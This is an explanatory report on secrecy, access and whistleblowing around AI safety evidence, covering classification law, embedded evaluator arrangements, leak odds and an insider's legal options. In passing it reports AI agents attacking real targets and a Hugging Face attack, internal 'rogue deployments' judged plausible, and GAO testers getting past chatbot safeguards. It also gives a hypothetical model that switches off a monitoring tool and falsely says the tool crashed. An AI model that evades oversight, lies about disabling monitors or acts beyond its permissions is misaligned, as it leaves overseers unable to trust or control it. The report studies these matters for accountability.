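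People with access to the most sensitive intelligence must also submit their writing on related subjects for prepublication review, in which officials check it for secrets. The reviewers may remove only classified material, but they can take months. Skipping the review is risky even if the text contains no secrets. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it, and the government conceded for the purposes of the case that it contained nothing classified. In 1980 the Supreme Court still let the government take his earnings from the book.

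An independent evaluator who joins the most secret tests could therefore need official approval to write about similar tests years later. That is a serious restriction on someone whose job is to inform the public, and some of the best evaluators might reasonably refuse to accept it.

### Staff of Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI is part of a government department, so its staff are Crown servants under the Official Secrets Act 1989. The Act also covers government contractors, which would include an outside tester working for AISI.

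Leaking a document is a crime under the Act only if the information concerns a protected subject, mainly security and intelligence, defence, international relations or crime. For most Crown servants, the disclosure must also do damage or be likely to. Whether the document is stamped "secret" doesn't decide the matter. An AISI employee who leaked the transcripts in which one model typed the same apology thousands of times might lose their job, but would probably not break the Act. Leaking a transcript that contains a working attack on a hospital's computers could break it, because the Act covers disclosures that are likely to lead to a crime. Commercial secrets are not a protected subject, so information isn't covered just because a developer gave it to AISI in confidence.

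The rule is much stricter for members of the intelligence services, who commit an offence by disclosing anything about security or intelligence that they learned at work, even if the disclosure does no damage. A minister can extend this rule by written notice to others whose work is connected with those services. An AISI employee who tested models alongside GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, could receive such a notice.

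In 2002 the House of Lords confirmed that people charged under the strict rule can't argue in their defence that the disclosure was in the public interest. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended a public interest defence in 2020, but Parliament has not added one. An official who wants to raise a concern lawfully has to use an authorised route or get permission to disclose.

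### The H-bomb article

These laws mostly punish people after they disclose something. American courts very rarely stop publication in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

The closest thing to a precedent for dangerous technical information is *United States v. The Progressive*. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had used published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants to figure out how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate on nuclear weapons. In March 1979, after *The Progressive* magazine refused to let the Energy Department rewrite his article, the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to block its publication.

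Judge Robert Warren said he would think "a long, hard time before I'd give a hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin", then the dictator of Uganda. Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide and that building the weapon would take a large industrial effort. But he considered wrongly restricting speech less serious than wrongly allowing an article that might contribute to nuclear war. He granted the order, relying partly on the Atomic Energy Act, which specifically allows injunctions. No such statute had applied in the Pentagon Papers case.

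The order lasted about six months. During that time, a researcher found reports with similar information on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, where officials had placed them by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had reached much the same conclusions as Morland. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article in its November issue. No higher court ruled on whether Warren had been right.

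The case gives the government a strong argument for blocking publication of an AI transcript that contains a nuclear weapon design. For a transcript about hacking or deception, no law like the Atomic Energy Act authorises an injunction, so the government would have to meet the much harder test from 1971. An injunction would also be less useful now than in 1979, because a leaked file can spread to thousands of computers before a judge rules.

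### Routes to release

Officials who classify information are supposed to decide when it will be declassified, either on a set date or after an event such as the repair of a software flaw. If they can't identify a date or event within ten years, the information normally stays classified for ten years, and they can extend this to 25. By then, the model will probably be of only historical interest. Senior officials can release information early if they judge that the public interest outweighs the damage, but nobody can make them do so.

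Anyone may ask an agency to review whether a document still needs to be classified, a process called mandatory declassification review. A requester who is refused can appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. In its first two decades, the panel released at least some further text in roughly 70% of the documents it ruled on. But appeals can take years, and the requester must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, which is hard to do for a transcript they have never heard of. Restricted Data has its own declassification process under the Atomic Energy Act.

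The Freedom of Information Act lets a requester sue for records, and the government must then show that it classified them properly. Judges usually defer to the agency's account of the danger of disclosure and do not weigh it against the public interest. The Department of Justice's summary of *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) describes a dispute over redactions to a letter from two senators, in which the court's "driving inquiry" was whether disclosure would improperly reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods.

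British law takes slightly more account of the public interest. Officials must usually weigh that interest before withholding information on national security grounds, and a requester can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal. But any information that GCHQ supplied to AISI, or that relates to GCHQ, is exempt regardless of the public interest.

Executive Order 13526 also forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to save anyone from embarrassment. In practice, this ban rarely helps expose a botched safety test, because a challenger has to show why an official classified something, and the official can nearly always point to a genuine security reason as well. An earlier order with the same ban was in force when the army classified its internal report on the abuse at Abu Ghraib as secret, and the public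 read the report because someone leaked it. When reporters asked Donald Rumsfeld why it was classified, he referred them to whoever had classified it.

### What changed in 2026

In 2026, the White House moved more testing to the government without changing the ownership rule. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners, with nondisclosure rules to protect the developers' secrets.

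The government can classify the results of these tests because it produces them, but a developer's own tests of the same model remain unclassified. As a result, more evidence will be classified, particularly evidence about hacking, although the definition has not changed. This trend had started before the order. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that new agreements between CAISI and three developers allowed testing in classified environments.

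CAISI also stopped publishing unclassified findings. About a week after the order, administration officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent two White House officials a letter about the reported halt. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* found that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

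A halt like this is in one respect worse for the public than classification, because officials can leave an unclassified report unpublished without meeting the requirements for classifying one. An official who classifies a report must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do, set an end date and answer requests for review. The White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010) establishes a middle category for information that isn't classified but that other laws or policies protect. People can still request unpublished unclassified reports and information in this middle category under the Freedom of Information Act, though the government may claim exemptions other than the one for classified information.

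Even the rules for the new testing are not public. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the voluntary framework on 7 August and said it was not seeking classified information. Its *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 September, asks a court to order the release of the framework and the legal authority behind it. It cites an unnamed White House official who implied to reporters in August that the framework was unclassified, but said this did not mean officials would "broadcast" it to everyone.

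Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government first released 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. Then, on 30 October, it withheld another 30 records in full. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government's index lists a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government claimed three exemptions for this document, including the one for classified information.

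That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark. The official may have been speaking loosely, or only part of the document may be classified, although the government says it can't release any part separately. Someone may also have classified the document after the August request. Executive Order 13526 allows that, but only document by document and with a senior official personally involved or in charge. The judge can read the seven-page document in private and ask when it was classified.

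### Security and scrutiny

TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports the White House's argument that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to stay secret. This is plainly right for some parts. A hostile government could learn from detailed results which model to steal, and a transcript might describe an unrepaired flaw. Publishing the test questions would also spoil the test for future models.

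But secrecy also denies people the evidence they need to judge the government's decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. The NSA also has a stake in what it measures, because it breaks into foreign networks and could use a model that is good at hacking. The Federation proposes that the assessments be checked by federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. This would provide some verification without publication, though the public would have to trust the centres.

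Security is a much stronger reason to withhold test questions, methods and working attacks than to withhold counts and conclusions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, showed that an agency can publish its conclusions while withholding its methods. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO investigators got round the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in covert tests. In less than 12 hours of testing, they obtained information from each that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO published this finding in November but withheld the prompts and methods, and its detailed findings don't name the individual platforms.

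Readers of the GAO report still can't check its conclusions. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare platforms. But the public learned that the safeguards had failed, and the companies had to respond. AISI has also published results from its cyber tests, including the embarrassing runs in which agents attacked real targets.

American agencies could do the same for the classified tests by publishing how many models they tested, how many crossed the threshold and the margin of error. If even these figures would help an attacker, officials could delay publishing them until the developer had fixed the weakness. NNSA has a much stronger case for keeping its transcripts secret indefinitely, because a nuclear weapon design, like a nerve agent recipe, stays dangerous.

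## How many people can see the raw records?

Nobody keeps a public register of the people who can open raw safety evidence. The number depends on the record, since someone who can read one model's transcripts may have no access to another's. Any estimate has to start with the leading developers' total staff and narrow it.

### All staff of the leading developers

"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter asking the US government to pace AI development, had 1,386 signatories. Jasmine Wang, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, was among them. In a post that Zvi quotes, she guessed that the signatories were roughly 8–10% of all employees at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. That would put the labs' total staff at about 14,000 to 17,000, a starting point for estimating how many people can see the raw records.

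Wang must have assumed a total to arrive at a percentage, so the division only recovers her assumption.

Company headcounts provide a rough check on Wang's total. Anthropic had 3,000 employees in December 2025, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025). That would be about a fifth of the total, leaving 11,000 to 14,000 people for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI staff, xAI and any smaller developers she had in mind. The split is plausible, but the Anthropic figure is a year old, and Google and Meta employ far more people than work on their AI teams. The total could change by thousands depending on whether frontier lab staff includes people like the Google engineers who keep the data centres running.

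Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) repeats a higher estimate from the film *The AI Doc*, that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence. That figure may include academics and companies that Wang left out. Around 15,000 is a reasonable total for the frontier developers, but it includes recruiters, lawyers and sales staff who have no reason to open a safety transcript.

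### From all staff to people with access

The table narrows down the total. A figure is "counted" if an organisation has given an exact number for its own arrangement, "reported" if somebody has published it without showing how they reached it, and "inferred" if it depends on the assumption in the last column.

| Layer | Estimate | Kind of figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff of frontier developers | 14,000–17,000 | Reported | Wang's guess, roughly consistent with Anthropic's headcount |
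| Staff who can open some evaluation transcripts | 700–3,500 | Inferred | Assumes 5–20% of all staff |
| Staff with access to one of the most restricted models | 30–300 | Inferred | Assumes one or more project teams at a single company |
| Third-party evaluators inside a developer, November 2026 | At least 12 | Counted | Six from METR at Anthropic and six from Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| Government testers | 50–300 | Inferred | Assumes that only some technical staff at bodies such as AISI and CAISI have access |
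| Cleared officials who can see classified AI tests | Unknown | None | A security clearance is not enough without a work-related need to see the record |

The inferred figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The layers also overlap, so adding them up would count many people twice.

The people with access to a restricted model are not always the people who can read its records. For example, after OpenAI deactivated the internal model most involved in the July attack, even METR's investigators could not question it, but many people could still read its transcripts.

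The figure of 12 evaluators leaves out several groups that work with the companies on other terms, so the true number is probably a few dozen. The only available total for cleared officials is the US government's count of people eligible for access to classified information, which was about 4.2 million in October 2019. That total is almost useless here because nearly all of those people have nothing to do with AI.

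### What METR holds, and who inside METR can read it

An evaluator's access can mean anything from a login for a public chatbot to a desk in the developer's office. In a post about its own security, METR (2026) sorts the company data it handles into four classes, from least to most sensitive:

- Published data, such as transcripts and results already on its website.
- Generic model access, which covers unpublished results and transcripts from models that anyone can use.
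- Sensitive model access, which covers results and transcripts from private models, or any that include hidden chains of thought.
- Highly sensitive information, such as model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

The evidence the public most lacks is in the last two classes. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, for example, would count as sensitive because they included raw chains of thought.

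Few people at METR can read any particular record of this kind, because its confidentiality rules let only the researchers working on a model's evaluation see the model's output (METR, 2026). Everyone else knows the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff also learn that confirming they *don't* have access to a model can disclose something confidential, and that betting on a public prediction market could reveal inside knowledge.

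The same rules restrict what METR's staff can say in public. When they comment on a developer, they must use only public information. Outside official communications, they should also avoid blanket statements, such as that no lab is close to some ability. These precautions are sensible, but they prevent a researcher who reads something alarming from mentioning it in an interview, so what the public learns depends on what METR can put in its official reports.

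### Six METR staff at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started. The company wrote that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the information and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions".

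Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

The exclusion of architecture may matter because a model's design affects how much of its reasoning appears in words and how much happens in internal numbers that nobody can read directly. An evaluator who can't inspect the design may have to rely on the company's account of how much of the reasoning a transcript captures.

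Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require "narrowly defined" redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and in the lowest an evaluator investigates one narrow subject and needs approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing a single chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

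The first major assessment under the new arrangement showed the limits of METR's apparently strong terms within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR freely published its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers go faster.

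METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it showed overall. Two careful people could therefore read the same documents and disagree, but the public cannot read the redacted evidence and has to rely on METR's interpretation.

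### Narrower terms at OpenAI

OpenAI had tried a much smaller arrangement in the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, as reported in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

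OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, so a reader couldn't tell a complete summary from a heavily cut one. In the Hugging Face investigation, which overlapped with this pilot, the investigators could at least say whether an important cut remained unexplained.

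On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four groups. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will monitor training and help debug it, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The other two groups will examine how well OpenAI's tests and safeguards work.

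One of them, Apollo Research, gave the fullest account of its terms. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. According to a passage quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

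Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that a worrying test result never reached the company's leaders. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and no document proves it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and that this weakens Apollo's conclusions.

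Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week stay at OpenAI to review its alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Zvi notes that Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about.

| Arrangement | Outsiders | What the evaluators can tell the public about missing material |
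|---|---|---|
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring system, July–August | Two | Nothing about redactions on their own authority |
| Hugging Face investigation, July–August | Three | Whether an important redaction remained unexplained |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six | What kind of evidence is missing, and whether METR objects |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Six | How redactions and refusals to confirm affect its conclusions |

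Critics pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the outside teams' members and chooses which staff they can speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she compared the assessors to an "employee" without Slack who may discuss company information only with approved coworkers.

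OpenAI told the broadcaster NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The critics are right that the four groups will have much less access than an employee, though OpenAI let them in voluntarily and they will see material that no outsider normally sees. After an incident like the Hugging Face attack, an assessor who could read every transcript but no staff messages would learn what the agents did but very little about why nobody stopped them.

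### Can vetted readers stand in for the public?

Redwood Research's essay on risk reports proposes that outside experts check a company's redactions, and its approach could make such access useful to everyone else. The company, or ideally an outside team embedded in it, would first compile all the significant evidence about risk in one report. The vetted readers could ask for anything missing and would give the public their own opinion of the risk.

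METR has done something close to this several times. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report and agreed that the risk of sabotage by the models it covered was very low. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic revised the report during the process, and METR published its reviews of both versions.

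An outside reader would add little if it always agreed with the company, but in May METR (2026) publicly found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research. METR then published an updated review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and explained how the two reviews differed. People who read only the public version might have spotted the weak reasoning, as close readers of system cards have done, but they could not have known whether the redacted passages fixed it.

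Vetted readers can also compare companies, which no company can do from its own records alone. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models with raw chains of thought for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without permission, but could not have made these deployments hard to shut down.

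So the proposal partly meets the verification claim. Somebody outside the company checks the report against the evidence and can say if it is wrong. Everyone else can't repeat the check, so they have to trust that person, much as they now have to trust the company. This is a real improvement if the reviewers are independent and have different views, but a small one if the company picks a friendly reviewer.

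Much currently depends on METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, investigated the Hugging Face attack, examined OpenAI's monitoring and joined both companies' embedded programmes. A blind spot at METR could lead to the same mistake in all of this work. Redwood's essay suggests giving access to several groups with a wide range of views. A group might qualify by paying a large deposit, collecting signatures or getting appointed by a government, and its members might have to agree not to take money from any AI company for five years.

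Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, would struggle to qualify under that rule because Anthropic will pay it directly for its work and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties. The five-year rule would also deter some qualified people, who often move between evaluators and developers and would refuse to give up that option. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood's essay, concedes that an outsider might not judge much better than a company's own staff, at least where the company has a strong safety team. He also fears that companies would share less information internally if an outsider could read it.

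The proposal gives almost no support to the persuasion claim. Most people would still see only prose, with a second author's opinion attached. A trusted reader's endorsement might make people more certain that an incident happened, which is also the effect on which video had its largest advantage over text. But people would still not see an agent's own words, and nobody appears to have tested whether an endorsement from a group most people have never heard of changes how concerned they are.

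### The chance of a leak

Companies worry that outsiders who work inside their offices will take secrets to rivals. A simple model relates the chance of a leak to the number of people with access. If each of N people has the same chance p of leaking per year, and each decides independently, the chance of at least one leak within t years is

1 − e^(−Npt)

Here e^(−pt) is the chance that one person stays silent for the whole period. Multiplying the chances for all N people gives e^(−Npt), the chance that everyone stays silent. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one person speaks out. The physicist David Robert Grimes used a model of this kind in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) to estimate how long large conspiracies could stay hidden. The journal later published a correction, which anyone using his results should also read.

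Suppose that p is 0.1%, so that one person in a thousand leaks each year. This value is only an illustration.

| People with access | Chance of a leak within one year | Chance of a leak within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 26% | 78% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 15,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The results depend heavily on p, the chance that any one person leaks the secret in a given year. The lowest estimate in the original version of Grimes's paper was about four in a million, which would give a group of 15,000 people about a 6% chance of a leak in a year. His estimates may be too high because he based them on secrets that had come out, such as the surveillance that Snowden exposed, and his sample excluded secrets that nobody ever leaked.

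The assumption of equal access is false. With p at 0.1%, 15,000 people would produce about 15 leaks a year, but most of those people can't open the transcripts. An organisation can also make N much smaller for a single record. Under METR's rules, for example, even a METR researcher can't see the output of a model that a colleague is testing. For the most sensitive records, 300 or fewer is therefore more realistic than 15,000. People in a small group may also be more reluctant to leak, because an investigator would have fewer suspects.

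People also don't decide independently whether to disclose records. OpenAI's dismissal of Wang and two colleagues, which the company attributed to mishandling sensitive information, may have made everyone else more careful at the same time. A frightening incident could have the opposite effect on hundreds of people at once. The 1,386 people who signed the same letter evidently share some worries.

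Such shared influences can change the answer a lot. Suppose p is 0.01% in nine years out of ten and 0.91% in the tenth, when something has gone badly wrong. The average is still 0.1%, but for 300 people the chance of a leak is 3% in a quiet year and 93% in a bad one, which averages 12% a year instead of 26%. Leaks would be rarer than in the simple model and would tend to cluster just after an incident, when the public most wants the records.

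The formula also treats all leaks alike. An insider can describe an incident to a journalist in five minutes or photograph a page of a transcript. Copying 1,300 very long transcripts out of a monitored system is much harder, and may be nearly impossible for visitors whose devices never leave the building. The most likely leak is therefore a short excerpt chosen by one worried or angry person, without the base rates or the prompt. It could alarm people without giving them much to verify.

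Some records could get out without anyone deciding to leak them, and the chance of this has little to do with how many employees can keep a secret. In May 2026, METR accidentally exposed part of its transcript database through a public website. The database was supposed to contain only results from non-sensitive models, but some sensitive output had been included by mistake. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. Hackers who were probing METR's systems at the time had tried the same access point, though METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken anything. In a separate case, OpenAI's agents left their own messages on a public German wiki.

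The model is still useful for judging the companies' fear that outsiders will leak. If 300 employees can already read a record, adding six evaluators with the same p raises the chance of a leak within a year from 25.9% to 26.4%. The increase would be even smaller if Redwood's essay is right that embedded evaluators would probably leak less than employees. Each new group also brings its own servers, which can be left exposed, as METR's database was, so it makes sense to keep the records on the developer's machines. With that precaution, the risk of a leak is a weak reason for a company to limit access to one group of vetted readers.

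## What can an insider lawfully disclose, and to whom?

An employee can sometimes pass on raw safety evidence lawfully. Several laws protect people who disclose information about their employer to certain recipients, but giving the same information to someone else can lead to dismissal or a lawsuit. The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies, so an American employee has to work out which of several narrower laws covers her job, her information and the person she wants to tell.

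An imaginary engineer in San Francisco maintains the systems on which a leading developer trains its models. In a log she has permission to open, she finds a transcript of an unreleased model doing ordinary coding work. The model switches off a monitoring tool and tells staff that the tool crashed. A month later, the company claims in a system card that none of its models has ever interfered with monitoring. The table is a rough guide to her legal position.

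| Recipient | Can she describe what she saw? | Can she hand over the transcript? |
|---|---|---|
| A manager or internal investigator | Yes | Yes, if that person has permission to see it |
| California's attorney general or a federal regulator | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a violation of law | Usually, if she does so in confidence and takes only what she needs |
| A member of Congress | Probably | Uncertain, unless a committee subpoenas it |
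| Her own lawyer | Yes | Yes, in confidence, to report or investigate a suspected violation |
| A journalist | Only what isn't confidential | No |
| The public | Only what isn't confidential | No |

### Telling the employer

An insider runs the least legal risk by showing a transcript to a manager who already has access to such files. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a superior or to a colleague with the power to investigate it. SB 53 also protects reports of catastrophic danger that may not break any law. According to the text on FindLaw, it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and must share reports with its officers and directors each quarter, except with any officer or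 director whom the report accuses.

Anonymity may not protect the engineer for long. If only a dozen people have opened the transcript, the company could use its access logs to narrow the search to them.

She may also fall outside the second protection, which applies only to "covered employees", defined on FindLaw as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, says it is not yet clear how far this extends. It could include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident, or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risk. Contractors are not covered, although developers often hire them for red-teaming. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower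 Protections* reports that early drafts covered a wider group, including contractors.

Even a covered employee's disclosure has to meet SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic risk. According to LawAI, a danger of 49 deaths would not meet it, and hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents might not either. An employee would have to predict how many people could die, and whether in a single incident, before knowing whether the law protected her.

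The engineer has an easier route, because she can report a violation instead of a danger. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, and the system card may contain one. A model also deceived its developer to evade monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, so the company may have failed to report a critical safety incident. LawAI concludes that any employee, covered or not, can safely report either kind of violation if she has reasonable cause to suspect it. A transcript that contradicts a published report therefore gives its holder more legal protection than one that is only frightening.

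### Regulators and the attorney general

Under section 1102.5, an insider can go straight to a government agency without telling her employer first. SB 53 also lets covered employees report concerns about danger to the state's attorney general or "a federal authority". Reports of danger may not achieve much, however. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law, and that no federal body has established its authority over these risks.

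If the company fires her and she sues, she has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway, a rule that favours employees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which LawAI considers meagre for companies with revenue of more than $500 million, though damages from her lawsuit could cost the company far more.

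Neither California law addresses whether she may attach the transcript to her report. But a 2016 federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), protects her from liability under any federal or state trade secret law if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. It does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, and it does not excuse anyone who accesses files without permission.

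The immunity also doesn't stop the company from suing for breach of contract, but SB 53 bars developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects. It is still safer for her to copy as little as possible. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against Mary Cafasso, who had copied almost 11 gigabytes of files from a defence contractor because she suspected it of defrauding the government. The court thought she had taken far more than she could justify, and it left open whether a more selective copy would have been lawful. Copying one transcript is much easier to defend than copying thousands, though it provides weaker evidence of how often the behaviour occurs.

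The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is another possible recipient if the company has misled its investors. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. When penalties exceed $1 million, those awards range from 10% to 30% of the amount collected.

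Staff at a listed company have further protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which covers reports of shareholder fraud to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a superior. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026 (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*). The SEC route works only if the false claim about monitoring would have mattered to investors. After the autumn's incidents, a lawyer could credibly argue that it would have.

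### Members of Congress

Neither SB 53 nor the trade secret immunity mentions legislators. A member of Congress might well count as a "federal authority" or a government official, but the engineer would be relying on an argument that courts do not appear to have settled. If a committee subpoenaed the transcript from her, she would be legally required to produce it, even if she had signed a confidentiality agreement.

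An insider would be better off in New York, where labour law protects employees and contractors who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can disclose it to Congress, among other recipients, but are normally expected to try telling their employer first.

If her company has a federal contract, section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code could also protect her when she reports such a danger to a member of Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials. The company might argue that the danger has to involve the contract, but the statute applies that condition only to other kinds of wrongdoing.

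The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would remove most of this uncertainty. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who take information to a regulator, any member of Congress or a superior. It defines an "AI violation" to include a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, so the engineer would not need to identify a law that had been broken. If her employer retaliated, she could get her job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive her rights. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that existing law might not have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned the government.

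The bill would not settle whether she could hand over the transcript. It protects a "lawful act" of providing information, which leaves room to argue about how she obtained the file. It also does not mention journalists or the public.

Congress had not passed the federal AI whistleblower bill by late November 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The House version went to a committee in May 2025, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that the committee has never held a markup on it, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it.

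The bill's most likely route into law is through the annual defence bill. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the defence bill in June. The original bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding that protection. If neither version passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

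### Her own lawyer

A lawyer is the safest outsider to tell and, for most people, the best one to tell first. The trade secret immunity explicitly covers disclosure to lawyers, so the engineer can hand over the transcript itself. Privilege protects what she says when she asks for legal advice. The lawyer can then work out which law applies and contact an agency on her behalf.

Even so, the immunity may not end a lawsuit early. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued an employee, Timothy Loftus, who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. Loftus invoked the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because nothing yet showed which documents he had taken or whether he planned to use them to report a violation. A short dated note, written when she first suspected a violation and containing none of the company's secrets, would help the engineer avoid the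 same problem.

### Journalists and the public

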